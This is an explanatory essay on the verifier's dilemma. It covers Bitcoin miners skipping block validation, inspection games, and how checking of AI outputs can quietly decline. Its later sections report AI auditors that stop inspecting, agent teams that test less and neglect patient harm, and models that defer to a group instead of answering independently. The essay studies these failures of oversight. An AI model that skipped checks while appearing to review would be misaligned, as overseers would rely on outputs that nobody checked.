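# Does the verifier's dilemma predict a silent decline in the checking of AI outputs?

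## The argument and its premises

The verifier's dilemma is a problem in systems that depend on people or machines checking one another's work. When few participants cheat, checkers have no reason to spend resources on checking, but once they stop, cheating and errors go undetected. Blockchain researchers named the problem, and economists and computer scientists have since described similar incentives among those who check AI outputs.

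Suppose an AI system writes a weekly market report for ten teams in a company, and the company asks each team to check the report before relying on it. A proper check means tracing the figures back to their sources, which costs a team £50 of working time. One report in a hundred contains a serious mistake, and a missed mistake costs each team £2,000. For months nobody reports a fault, and each team can see that the other nine have ticked the box marked "reviewed". A team leader who is short of time may well conclude that the report is fine, or that somebody else would have noticed if it were not, and tick the box too. If all ten leaders reason this way, every team will have marked the report as reviewed although nobody has compared it with its sources. From here on, *c* is the cost of a check (£50), *q* is the share of wrong outputs (1%), *L* is the loss to each checker from a missed error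 (£2,000), and *N* is the number of checkers (ten).

Something similar may have happened in scientific peer review. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference, and published a list of 100 fabricated citations. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, counted 53 papers containing them, about 1% of those scanned, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Several reviewers can therefore miss an error that one search would expose. They may have missed these citations because each counted on the others to check, or because none thought checking references was part of the job.

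### Terms from game theory and blockchains

A payoff is the net benefit a party gets from an outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing its choice alone. AGSM's glossary *Strategic Game Theory* distinguishes pure strategies, which fix one course of action, from mixed strategies, in which a party chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities. A team that checks each report with 80% probability plays a mixed strategy.

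Free-riding here means skipping a costly check because someone else's check would protect you too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three conditions for this temptation. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, members probably lose more than they gain by contributing, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others do. In the example, a check costs a team £50 and saves that team at most *qL*, or £20 on average, so the team does better to skip it whatever the other nine do. Yet an unchecked report costs the ten teams together £200 on average, so all of them would gain by paying £5 each towards a single check.

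If *L* were £10,000, a team that knew nobody else was checking would check, because £100 is more than £50. It would skip the check only if it hoped another team would do it. The encyclopedia counts such cases as free-rider problems too, and gives the example of a person who would rather not pay towards a large police force but would join a vigilante group if there were no police. The game models are needed to work out how often each team checks in these two cases.

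A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, with no central bookkeeper. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* set out the original design, in which the network adds transactions to a growing chain that nobody can change without redoing the computation behind it. Participants called miners gather transactions into blocks and attach each new block to an earlier one. Miners should verify the earlier block first, as Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) explain in *It Takes Two*. This step, called block validation, earns the miner no reward and delays work on the next block, a point that *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) credits to Luu and colleagues.

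Zhao and colleagues put the dilemma in three steps. If a system is secure against cheats, no rational party cheats. If nobody cheats and checking has a cost, a checker does best to report "success" without looking. If every checker does that, the system is no longer secure. Zhao and colleagues also prove that no scheme of rewards has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which both sides are honest if a checker can report only success or failure, honest work always passes and checking has a cost. This is because the right report is always "success" when all the work is honest, so a checker who sends it without looking collects the same reward and saves the cost.

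The argument about AI outputs doesn't require anyone to cheat. The system that writes the market reports makes mistakes at rate *q* whether or not anyone checks them, so the argument has to rest on the checkers' costs and their reliance on one another.

### The five premises

1. A check costs the checker something.
2. A check that finds nothing earns the checker nothing.
3. Another party's check protects me as well as my own would.
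4. A skipped check looks the same as one that the output passed.
5. Nothing else, such as duty, liability, an assigned role or an instruction, keeps checking up.

The conclusion is that checking declines and nobody notices. Checking takes effort and brings no reward, so each checker has a reason to skip it, and being protected by other teams' checks removes the main reason not to. Because a skipped check leaves the same record as a real one, nobody penalises the team that skipped it, and no other team learns that it should step in.

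Few would dispute that checking AI outputs takes time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief. One reads it against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. Most of the 28-minute difference is time spent checking.

Whether workers earn anything for a check that finds no error depends on what their employer rewards. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi write in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026) that institutions typically judge workers by outcomes and ignore how they reached them. Under that rule, someone who reads a sound report carefully earns the same as someone who reads it carelessly. Fahn and Li expect firms to get too little verification for as long as they reward production. Paying for accurate results has a limited effect, because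 a check improves the result only when there is an error to find. If a check costs £50, the bonus for each error caught would have to be £5,000 when 1% of reports are wrong, and £50,000 when 0.1% are. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves the general result that pay based on accuracy stops sustaining effort as AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon similarly conclude that the pay needed for steady oversight climbs steeply as errors become rare, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. An employer could pay for checking itself instead, but would then need some way to tell whether it took place.

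The argument assumes that others' checks protect me, which turns a private temptation to skip checking into a shared problem. For this reason, Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki (2024), in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, treat the verifier's dilemma as a free-rider problem. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that a person's fact-checking is worth more when the neighbours check too, so checking encourages checking. Which assumption fits depends on the work. A wrong figure in a shared report needs finding only once, but a person who filters falsehoods out of a social network achieves little if everyone nearby keeps passing them on. The premise that others' checks protect me also weakens if the ten teams use different tables of the report, since a check of one table doesn't help a team that relies on another.

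The sources disagree on whether others can tell when checking is skipped. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes institutions whose reviewers have more cases than they can handle, but which appear to outsiders to work because they go on approving cases and reporting throughput as before. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise points out that a manager can't judge the depth of review from a count of AI-written code that went through a human approval step. But people who have to use the output can sometimes tell. In the survey behind *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described colleagues who passed on AI output without reviewing or editing it and left the recipients to verify it. When senders did not disclose how they had handled the output, recipients looked for traces of human attention and trusted the sender less if they found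 none.

Making skipped checks visible does not necessarily restore checking either. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation in which verification collapsed when people could see others using AI output unverified, and rose to nearly complete when they could see others verifying. Because checking can decline even when people see it being skipped, invisibility mainly supports the part of the conclusion that says the decline goes "unnoticed".

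The easiest premise to challenge is that nothing else sustains checking. Scientific referees review papers for little or no pay. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) notes that their effort rests on professional norms, reputation and the design of the institution, and cites a 2014 experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sándor in which referees responded to institutional incentives without market wages.

Assigned roles can matter even when every checker is an AI agent. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), either a single agent or a manager agent with eight coder agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs under a limit, but it could not do both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59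 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The teams tested the assembled program on real data less often, and when they found the harm, they tried to fix it less often. Neither adding reviewers nor telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program reliably closed the gap. Making one coder the safety lead worked on three of the five models, and combining a lead with a written safety specification worked on all five. On a second task, building a news recommender, the combination fell short on one model.

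Like the instruction that failed here, the one the company in the example gave its ten teams was addressed to everybody. The parallel is limited, though, because the agents had nothing to lose by running a test or by leaving a patient untreated. Srinivasan and colleagues describe them as keeping to their assigned tasks, which is different from weighing what they would gain or lose by testing.

### What counts as silent decline

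Silent decline is a fall in real checking below the level the parties would jointly choose, while the record still shows outputs as reviewed. The level they would choose depends on how *c* compares with the expected loss to all of them, *NqL*. In the example, these are £50 and £200, so the ten teams would agree on one check per report, provided that a single check finds whatever is wrong. If nine teams skip and one checks, the record contains nine false ticks, but there is no silent decline because the agreed level of checking has been met. Silent decline begins when the last team also skips and still ticks its box. If the teams leave their boxes blank when they skip, the decline is open.

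The definition also requires checking to decline over time, but the five premises alone yield only a low level of checking, so a decline needs a further cause. More teams may start to use the report, the AI system may improve, or a long run without reported faults may persuade everyone that *q* is lower than it is.

A sensible decision to check less can look the same from outside. If only one report in a thousand were wrong, *NqL* would be £20, and the teams would be right to stop paying £50 for checks. Lijo calculates a similar threshold for one worker who counts all the downstream time a missed defect takes. If a defect takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to put right if missed, checking takes more time than it saves when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Checking less is sensible only if the worker has the error rate right. When Lijo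 told an AI reviewer that the drafts came from a system ten times more reliable than it was, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

Fatigue differs from free-riding because a tired checker is still trying. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that scrutiny weakens under mental load and time pressure, and they distinguish this from their own model, in which unbiased workers verify less because it is in their interest. One way to separate fatigue from free-riding is to remove the other checkers and keep the workload the same, since a lone reviewer still tires but has nobody to rely on.

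When checking fails for lack of skill, by contrast, more effort does not help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments in which a bonus for accuracy did not raise raters' overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance, though it did seem to help on harder items. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain the NeurIPS citations, since anyone can look up a title.

### Three settings

The premise that nothing else sustains checking is most doubtful where several reviewers work in one organisation, because a manager can name the person responsible, inspect the work and punish neglect. But a reviewer personally bears only part of what the organisation loses from an error, which makes *L* small in the reviewer's own calculation. Colleagues also pass work to one another. One respondent in the co-worker survey complained that people who send AI text with a request to verify it are "subcontracting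 the work" to the recipient.

Several organisations can rely on one evaluator without any manager overseeing them all, such as hospitals that buy the same diagnostic model based on the same test report. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats verification by firms that deploy AI as a public good, because one firm's effort produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that all can use, while that firm pays the full cost and gets only a small part of the benefit. In its model, firms verify too little whenever they bear less than the full social loss from a failure. Strict liability and compulsory insurance would raise the share they bear, so whether firms have an incentive to keep checking without a common manager depends largely on the law.

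When AI agents review AI agents, *c* and *L* fall on whoever runs them, but an agent can still behave as though it were free-riding. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) covers 22,500 interactions in which each of three leading models could either work out an answer independently or go along with a group, though no agents actually exchanged messages. The models stopped answering independently at a threshold of about two, which suggests that a small group is enough. Operators have one advantage over the managers of human reviewers, which is that they can rewrite every agent's instructions at once.

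## Why miners skip block validation

The term "verifier's dilemma" comes from mining, where the dilemma is easier to measure than in an office. Checking a block and missing an error both cost a miner mining income.

### What a check costs a miner

To add a block, a miner must solve a puzzle by guessing until a guess works. In Bitcoin, somebody succeeds about every ten minutes. The winner collects newly created coins plus the fees from the block's transactions. The other miners then drop the old puzzle and start on a new one, so that they can add the block that follows the winner's. A miner with a tenth of the network's computing power can expect to win a tenth of the blocks if it spends as much time guessing as everyone else.

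Validating a new block takes time that a miner could spend on the next puzzle, because it means re-running all the block's transactions. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) point out in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* that other miners earn nothing for this work, since the transaction fees go to the miner who put the transactions in the block. Miners may agree to validate anyway if it takes almost no time, but if it takes longer, those who validate start the next puzzle later than those who don't. Skipping validation is also risky, because a miner who builds on an invalid block earns nothing if the rest of the network rejects it.

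Here *c* is the income a miner forgoes while validating, *q* is the share of blocks that are invalid, and *L* is the income it loses by building on an invalid block. Unlike the £2,000 in the market-report example, *L* depends on what the other checkers do. A colleague who checks the report protects the team leader who skipped it, whereas a miner who validates a block and rejects it makes a careless rival's work on top of that block worthless. Other miners' checks also help the careless miner, because they discourage anyone from spending computing power on invalid blocks and so keep *q* low. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) concludes that a miner can't tell whether validation pays without knowing whether the others are validating, building on the block without looking, or going back to an earlier block and leaving out the transaction that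 takes so long to check.

*Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (Luu, Teutsch and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "verifier's dilemma" for a miner's choice of whether to validate a block. The paper focuses mainly on cryptocurrencies such as Ethereum, where a transaction can contain a program that every miner has to run. Once running it takes more than trivial effort, an attacker can either waste the miners' computing power or get them to accept a wrong result. Rational miners then have good reason to accept an unvalidated blockchain. Ethereum limits the computation in a block, which according to Jain and colleagues reduces the problem without removing it.

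Bitcoin transactions are simpler to check, so the delay comes largely from waiting for data. Each block has a header, a short summary that includes the solution to the puzzle. *Leveraging the Verifier's Dilemma to Double Spend in Bitcoin* (Cao, Decouchant and Yu, 2023) explains that headers often travel faster than the transactions they summarise. A miner can start on the next block as soon as the header arrives, before it has the transactions to validate.

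### The forks of July 2015

In the first half of 2015, Bitcoin was moving to a stricter rule, called BIP66, on the format of digital signatures. Miners signaled that they were ready to enforce it by putting a new version number in their blocks. Once 950 of the latest 1,000 blocks carried that number, upgraded miners were to reject any block with the old one. The count reached 950 early on 4 July, and shortly afterwards a small miner that had not upgraded produced a block with the old number. This was bound to happen eventually, since up to 5% of blocks still came from such miners.

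The upgraded miners should have ignored the invalid block. But miners with roughly half of the network's computing power did not fully validate blocks, and they built on it. These same miners had used their version number to signal that they would enforce the rule, much as a ticked "reviewed" box on the market report signals that someone has checked it.

According to Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks*, a miner called BTC Nuggets produced the first block of the first fork. Two of the largest mining pools then built on it, with F2Pool adding four blocks and AntPool adding one. (A pool is a group of miners who combine their computing power and share the income.) The fork lasted an hour and 40 minutes, and a second one, of three blocks, followed on the evening of 5 July. Several large miners lost over $50,000 of income. The forks also put non-miners at risk, because lightweight wallets rely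 on miners to validate earlier blocks before building on them. Such a wallet could show a payment as confirmed even though the network was about to discard the block containing it, and users had to wait for 30 more blocks than usual before trusting a payment.

All five blocks that F2Pool and AntPool added were empty apart from the miner's own reward. Empty blocks are expected from miners working from a header alone, because they don't yet know which transactions the previous block contains and could repeat one. The last block of the second fork held 1,597 transactions, so its miner was probably not working from a header alone and may not have upgraded.

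The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd explained the motive in *Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations* (2015), while the first fork was still going on. He wrote that miners often receive a header a few seconds to tens of seconds before they can finish validating the block, so they had modified their software to mine on top of the longest chain they had heard of, validated or not. Ten seconds is 1.7% of the average time between Bitcoin blocks and 30 seconds is 5%, which is a lot of income in a business with thin margins. Todd also thought that any invalid block could have caused the fork, given the software miners were running, and that the new signature rule only happened to trigger it.

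Developers called the practice SPV mining, after "simplified payment verification", the method by which lightweight wallets check headers and leave the rest to others.

### Wilcox's prediction

On 11 July 2015, a week after the first fork, Nathan Wilcox posted *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue* to the Bitcoin developers' mailing list. He imagined a network in which everyone validates except one miner, Charlie the Cheapskate. Charlie avoids the work of validating and runs little risk, but if all the others make the same bet, nobody validates, and skipping becomes very expensive for everyone. Wilcox was most troubled that nobody could tell how many miners were skipping validation, since a miner who skips it leaves no trace until it builds on an invalid block. He worried that more miners would skip validation over time, and that forks like those of July would last longer as a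 result. A speaker at the 2019 Scaling Bitcoin conference made a related observation in *Proof of verification for proof of work*, that anyone being able to verify a block does not guarantee that anyone has.

Wilcox also described how a malicious miner could exploit miners who skip validation. The attacker puts an invalid transaction into a block and gives up the reward for that block. The miners who don't validate build on the invalid block, while the attacker keeps mining the valid chain, where it has fewer competitors and wins a larger share of the blocks.

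Jorge Timón replied that this attack was why all miners ought to validate. Wilcox compared this to saying all factories ought to stop polluting, which has little effect on a factory that saves money by dumping its waste. He added that he was not sure these incentives explained the miners' behavior, and that other incentives might outweigh them.

Two replies from another participant, Tier Nolan, weakened the prediction more. Nolan argued that skipping validation is safe for everyone as long as it is brief. If 99% of blocks arrive in full and pass validation within 30 seconds of their headers, a miner can start mining on the header immediately and give up after 60 seconds if the rest of the block has not arrived. Wilcox asked whether miners would be tempted to keep extending this limit. Nolan thought not, because a block that is still missing after a minute or two is increasingly likely to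 be invalid, and miners who stay with it soon lose more than they gain.

Nolan also pointed out that a miner who has not validated the previous block has to leave its own block empty, and so earns no transaction fees. Checking therefore earns the miner something even when it finds nothing wrong, contrary to the second premise of the argument. Wilcox accepted this and expected it to matter more once fees became comparable to the reward of new coins.

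The exchange distinguishes miners who delay the check by a few seconds from miners who never do it, although both are called "skipping." F2Pool and AntPool kept extending an invalid chain for well over an hour, so any time limit in their software was not working.

### How much a miner gains by skipping

Nobody in that discussion could quantify the incentive. Alharby, Lunardi, Aldweesh and van Moorsel estimated it for Ethereum in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*. They collected about 324,000 transactions that created or ran programs on Ethereum and timed 200 runs of each on a desktop computer. They then fitted statistical distributions to these times and used them to simulate the network, with some miners validating and one not.

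Ethereum measures computation in units called gas and caps the gas that a block can use. In 2020 the cap, or block limit, was about 8 million. A full block of that size took 0.23 seconds to validate on average, and blocks arrived about every 12.4 seconds. If every block is valid, the researchers' equations for a single miner who skips simplify to

gain = (1 − *a*)*V* / (*T* + *aV*)

where *a* is the miner's share of the network's computing power, *V* is the time it takes to validate a block, and *T* is the average time between blocks. A miner doesn't need to check its own blocks, so skipping saves it the time *V* on the remaining share, 1 − *a*. The small addition to *T* in the denominator reflects the time that the others lose by validating the skipper's blocks. The last column of the table applies the formula to a miner with 10% of the computing power.

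| Block limit (million gas) | Average time to validate a block (seconds) | Extra income from skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.23 | 1.7% |
| 16 | 0.46 | 3.3% |
| 32 | 0.87 | 6.3% |
| 64 | 1.56 | 11% |
| 128 | 3.18 | 22% |

At the block limit of the time, miners had little incentive to skip validation. The incentive grows almost in proportion to the time validation takes, and it is stronger for small miners because they have more of other people's blocks to check. At a limit of 128 million, a miner with 5% of the mining power would gain 24% by skipping, while one with 40% would gain about 14%. At the higher limits, the simulations gave slightly lower gains than the equations.

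These figures are at the upper end of what a miner could expect. Alharby and colleagues assumed that every block was full and contained only programs, although many real transactions are simple payments that take hardly any time to check. They also timed everything on one ordinary computer, and a miner with a faster machine would lose less time. Spreading the work over several processors also reduces the time lost. With four processors, the 22% gain falls to about 12% if 40% of transactions cannot run at the same time as others.

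The results so far assume that *q* is zero. The researchers also tested a nonzero *q* by adding a node with 4% of the network's computing power that produced only invalid blocks. At the 8 million limit, the miner with 10% of the power now lost about 5% of its expected income by skipping validation, where before it had gained a little. At 128 million it still gained 13.6%, because validation took so long that the time saved outweighed the occasional wasted block. Larger miners lost a larger share of their income at the 8 million limit, from about 3% for a miner with 5% of the power to about 24% for one with 40%. This may be because a large miner that has followed an invalid branch can keep extending it for longer before the valid chain overtakes it.

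Deliberately inserting invalid blocks is one way to keep miners validating, but honest miners would then spend time checking blocks that exist only to be rejected. Alharby and colleagues expected Ethereum to be very hesitant to do this for that reason. The experiment also supports the dilemma's central claim that miners gain more from skipping validation when there are fewer invalid blocks.

### What happened after 2015

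Wilcox predicted that skipping would spread and that the network would become more fragile. Skipping continued, but there is no sign that it spread, and miners do not seem to have repeated the forks of July 2015.

The evidence that miners kept skipping validation after the July 2015 forks comes mostly from empty blocks. In August 2015, a participant in the mailing-list thread *Miners are struggling with blocks far smaller than 750KB blocks* (2015) listed five empty blocks that AntPool, F2Pool and BTCChina had found between 29 and 73 seconds after the previous block. By 2017, few blocks were empty. BitMEX Research's *Empty Block Data by Mining Pool* puts them at 1.8% of AntPool's blocks and 1.3% of F2Pool's for the year to late August, with other large pools ranging from none to 2.4%. Kyle Torpey reported in Bitcoin Magazine that the number of empty blocks had "massively declined" over about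 a year. AntPool would not tell him why it still mined any.

Cao and colleagues found that six pools, which together had more than 60% of Bitcoin's computing power, published empty blocks between January 2021 and February 2022. They treat this as evidence that miners still build on blocks they have not validated. But their figure counts all of a pool's computing power even if the pool published only a handful of empty blocks, so it isn't comparable to the "about half" of July 2015. An empty block also doesn't prove that its miner skipped validation, because a pool may validate the previous block promptly and hand out an empty template while it chooses transactions for the next one.

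The pools' own software provides more direct evidence. *Vulnerability Disclosure*, on b10c.me, reports a Bitcoin developer's finding that in early 2024 ViaBTC, then the fourth-largest pool, started mining on a new block after checking only its header. Another post on the site, *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (2025), describes how AntPool and several associated pools begin each round with an empty template. In three races between competing blocks in December 2024, AntPool took 16 to 22 seconds to replace that template with a valid one. In March 2025 the pools spent about 35 seconds mining a block that could never have been valid, because a bug of their own made it claim more new coins than the rules allow. Neither the December delays nor the March error proves that the pools had failed to validate another miner's block.

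Skipping validation does visible harm only when an invalid block appears, and a few have appeared since 2015. In January 2017, a pool using the alternative software Bitcoin Unlimited mined an oversized block. One of that software's developers told Bitcoinist that every miner abandoned the block, including the one that had mined it. In July 2019, AntPool lost at least $150,000 on a block that claimed 13.26 bitcoins when the rules allowed 12.5, according to FXStreet's *BitMEX Research* (2019). In April 2023, F2Pool lost more than $300,000 on two blocks that each contained 80,003 signature operations, three over the limit. *Invalid F2Pool blocks 783426 and 784121 (April 2023)* (b10c.me, 2024) traces the invalid blocks to an outdated modification of the pool's software.

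In the fifth case, in September 2023, MARA Pool sorted a block's transactions by fee, which put some ahead of the transactions they depended on. The mistake cost the pool about $170,000, according to b10c.me's *Invalid MARAPool block 809478* (2023). Another pool, Foundry, mined the valid block at that position in the chain, according to The Block's *Marathon Digital mines invalid Bitcoin block in transaction ordering error*.

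None of these accounts mentions another miner building on one of the five blocks. If nobody did, that is evidence against the worst form of Wilcox's prediction. Suppose half of the computing power still belonged to miners who never went back to validate. Each invalid block would then have had about an even chance of being extended by the next block found, and the chance that none of the five was extended would have been only about 3%. The record is weak evidence about miners who only postpone the check. The whole network finds a block within 30 seconds of the last one only about 5% of the time, so those miners would probably not have built on any of the five.

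The public record may also be incomplete. A contributor to the discussion *Introducing the merge mining monitor* (2026) describes a period of about 20 hours in which Foundry lost a series of blocks that no monitor of the Bitcoin network detected, at a cost of about 46.9 bitcoins. The contributor wonders whether the blocks were invalid but offers no proof. The split that divided Bitcoin on 8 August 2026 does not belong on the list. ViaBTC's *Bitcoin BIP-110 Chain Split* (2026) describes nodes that disagreed about which blocks to accept because they applied different rules, which can happen even when everyone validates carefully.

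One likely reason skipping did not spread is that validating a block now delays miners less. Bitcoin nodes can send each other compact blocks, which leave out the transactions that the recipient already has, so a miner spends less time waiting for the full block and gains less by starting without it. The fees that a miner forgoes with an empty block also discourage skipping, as Nolan expected. Both explanations are inferences from the incentives, and no one has tested them against what the pools do. Fewer cheats or mistakes can't be the reason, since a low *q* makes skipping more attractive. Bitcoin miners produce over 50,000 blocks a year, and so few are known to be invalid that *q* is thousands of times smaller than the 4% that deterred skipping in the Ethereum simulation.

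A drawback of compact blocks is that nodes relay them before fully validating them, to save time. According to b10c.me, this is probably how F2Pool's two invalid blocks spread through the network, since nodes would not normally have relayed them.

Skipping validation even briefly may be dangerous if an attacker exploits it. Cao and colleagues develop a more elaborate version of the attack that Wilcox described. The attacker mines new blocks but publishes only their headers, so miners who don't wait for the transactions work on a chain that nobody else will ever accept. In their simulations, an attacker with 20% of the computing power slowed the growth of the public chain by 69% when miners with another 50% worked from headers.

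The attacker can use this delay to build a rival chain in secret and spend the same coins twice. If no miners work from headers, an attacker with 20% of the power succeeds about 1% of the time. If some do, the chance rises to as much as 87% when those miners stack one unvalidated header on another, but only to 12% when they require everything before the latest header to be complete. In this model, a modest limit on skipping, like the one Nolan proposed, therefore removes most of the danger.

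Ethereum is a different test because it gave up mining in September 2022. Alharby and colleagues had warned two years earlier that such a change could make skipping more tempting, because without the mining puzzle, validation would make up a larger share of the remaining computation, and a participant who took too long over it might miss the time slot for proposing a block. Under the new system, participants deposit money, take turns to propose blocks, and earn rewards for voting promptly on the blocks of others. Nobody loses a mining race by checking any more, and a vote for a block that the network rejects earns less than a correct one. But the reward is for voting with the majority, so a participant who does that without re-running the transactions earns as much as one who has checked them all.

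## Game models with one checker and with several

After the forks of July 2015, Bitcoin miners kept skipping some validation but not all of it. Game theory predicts this kind of partial checking when someone is ready to exploit a lapse. It predicts a worse outcome when errors are accidental and any of several people could catch them, as with the ten teams and their market report.

### One checker and one possible cheat

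In an inspection game, one party may cheat and another decides whether to spend resources on checking. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) analyzes such a game for optimistic rollups. A rollup processes transactions away from the main blockchain and posts only the results to it. An optimistic rollup accepts each result unless a watcher proves it wrong within a set period.

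The poster of a result puts down a deposit, *R*, which goes to the checker if the checker exposes a false claim. If the checker doesn't check, a false claim earns the poster *G* and costs the checker *L*. On a rollup, *G* could be all the funds users have deposited. A check still costs *c*, but *q* is now the share of claims that the poster chooses to falsify.

| | The claim is false | The claim is true |
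|---|---|---|
| **The checker checks** | Checker gets *R* − *c*, cheat loses *R* | Checker loses *c*, other party gets 0 |
| **The checker skips** | Checker loses *L*, cheat gets *G* | Both get 0 |

A checker who always checks pays *c* every time and collects *R* whenever the claim is false, which averages *qR* − *c* per claim. A checker who always skips loses *qL* on average. The two policies do equally well when

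*qR* − *c* = −*qL*, which gives *q* = *c* / (*R* + *L*)

If cheating were more common than this, the checker would check every claim, and cheating would no longer benefit the cheater. If it were less common, the checker would never check, and cheating would carry no risk.

The same reasoning fixes how often the checker checks. Let *p* be the share of claims that the checker examines. A false claim then earns *G* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *R* with probability *p*, while an honest claim earns nothing. Cheating and honesty pay equally well when

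(1 − *p*)*G* = *pR*, which gives *p* = *G* / (*R* + *G*)

Suppose a check costs £1, the deposit is £50, the checker loses £50 if a false claim passes, and the cheat stands to gain £200. Then *q* is 1/100 and *p* is 200/250, so 1% of claims are false and the checker examines 80% of all claims. A false claim passes only if the checker skips it, so 0.2% of all claims, or one in 500, are false and get through. Mamageishvili and Felten regard failure rates of this kind as an upper limit, because some real checkers care about their reputation or feel a duty to check.

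A checker can have an 80% checking rate without deciding at random whether to check each claim. The effort a check takes may vary a little from day to day in ways that only the checker can see. If the checker skips checks on the days when they take the most effort, the skipping looks random to everyone else, and the percentages are about the same as if it were.

The formula for *p* does not include the cost of a check, so if a better tool halves that cost, the checker still examines 80% of claims. But the cheating rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, because checking is now worthwhile when fewer claims are false.

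A larger deposit makes checking less frequent, even though the deposit is the checker's reward for exposing a cheat. The table shows the example with only the deposit changed.

| Deposit (*R*) | False claims | Claims checked | False claims that get through, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | 1.00% | 80% | 0.20% |
| £100 | 0.67% | 67% | 0.22% |
| £200 | 0.40% | 50% | 0.20% |
| £800 | 0.12% | 20% | 0.09% |

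The larger deposit deters cheating, so the checker has less to gain from checking. Checking falls until cheating is just worth the risk again. Mamageishvili and Felten show that failures are most common when the deposit, *R*, equals the square root of *GL*, which is £100 here, and become rarer as the deposit grows beyond that. With a deposit of £800, the checker checks only one claim in five, yet fewer than half as many false claims get through as with a deposit of £50. A fall in checking therefore doesn't prove that a system has become less safe.

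### Why full honesty is not an equilibrium

In every cell of the payoff table, one party would do better by changing its choice. If the claim is true and the checker checks it, the checker could save effort by skipping the check. If the checker skips, the other party gains by making a false claim. Checking a false claim is worthwhile, and once the checker checks, the other party does better to make a true claim, which brings both back to the first case.

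*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that no pure-strategy equilibrium has both sides honest, however many checkers there are. The proof concerns the task of verifying that somebody trained an AI model as claimed, and the table is a simple case of the theorem. A fixed bounty for catching cheats stops working as cheating becomes rare, just as accuracy bonuses stop working as AI errors become rare. Zhao and colleagues conclude that penalties can reduce cheating but cannot eliminate it. The theorem does not apply to payments for proven attention, because they require more from the checker than a verdict of success or failure.

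The theorem excludes the case in which everyone is honest all the time, but it does not show that checking collapses. In the example, the checker still examines four claims out of five. The argument of the verifier's dilemma is incomplete if it ends with nobody checking, because someone would then cheat and checking would become worthwhile again.

The equilibrium also depends on the checker being free to change how often it checks. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, considers a program on the blockchain that checks claims at random with a preset probability. Cheating loses money on average if this probability is above *G* / (*R* + *G*), or 80% in the example. A checker who chooses freely also checks 80% of claims, but 1% of claims are still false. With a preset rate of 81%, nobody cheats, because the program keeps checking even though it never finds a false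 claim, whereas a person would be tempted to stop.

Preset checks save little on a rollup, because a cheat could steal so much more than the deposit that the checking rate has to be close to 100%. Landis also points out that the dilemma was not yet a practical problem for rollups in 2023, since the existing ones did not let outsiders post results. These equilibria are predictions about a more open system, so no one could test them on the rollups of that time.

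### A solver and an auditor trained together

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same game between two AI models. One model, the solver, answers a question, and the other, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answer. The solver has some incentive to misbehave, for instance because its training has favored confident wrong answers over admissions of doubt. It loses reward if an audit exposes a bad answer. The auditor earns a reward for each bad answer it catches, loses some reward for every audit, and may also be penalized for challenging a good answer.

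In the mixed equilibrium,

share of bad answers = (audit cost + false-alarm penalty) / (catch reward + false-alarm penalty)

share of answers audited = temptation / (reward lost when an audit exposes a bad answer)

If the temptation is worth 200 to the solver and the penalty for exposure is 250, the auditor audits 80% of answers. If the auditor loses 1 per audit, gains 100 per catch and has no penalty for false alarms, 1% of answers are bad. Both rates match those on the imaginary rollup. Doubling the solver's penalty would halve the auditing, just as a larger deposit makes a human checker check less often.

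Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behavior more likely, which is narrower than its meaning for a person with a deposit at stake. Because the two models change their behavior gradually, they are not guaranteed to settle at the mixed equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards during training so that auditing doesn't decline as the solver improves.

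Agarwal and colleagues tested this with a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in both roles. The solver either wrote a program for a given task or declined. The auditor read the program and either wrote a test intended to make it fail or stayed silent. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor was staying silent 99.7% of the time by a little over halfway through training. They explain that correct programs had become common, which left the auditor too little incentive to keep inspecting.

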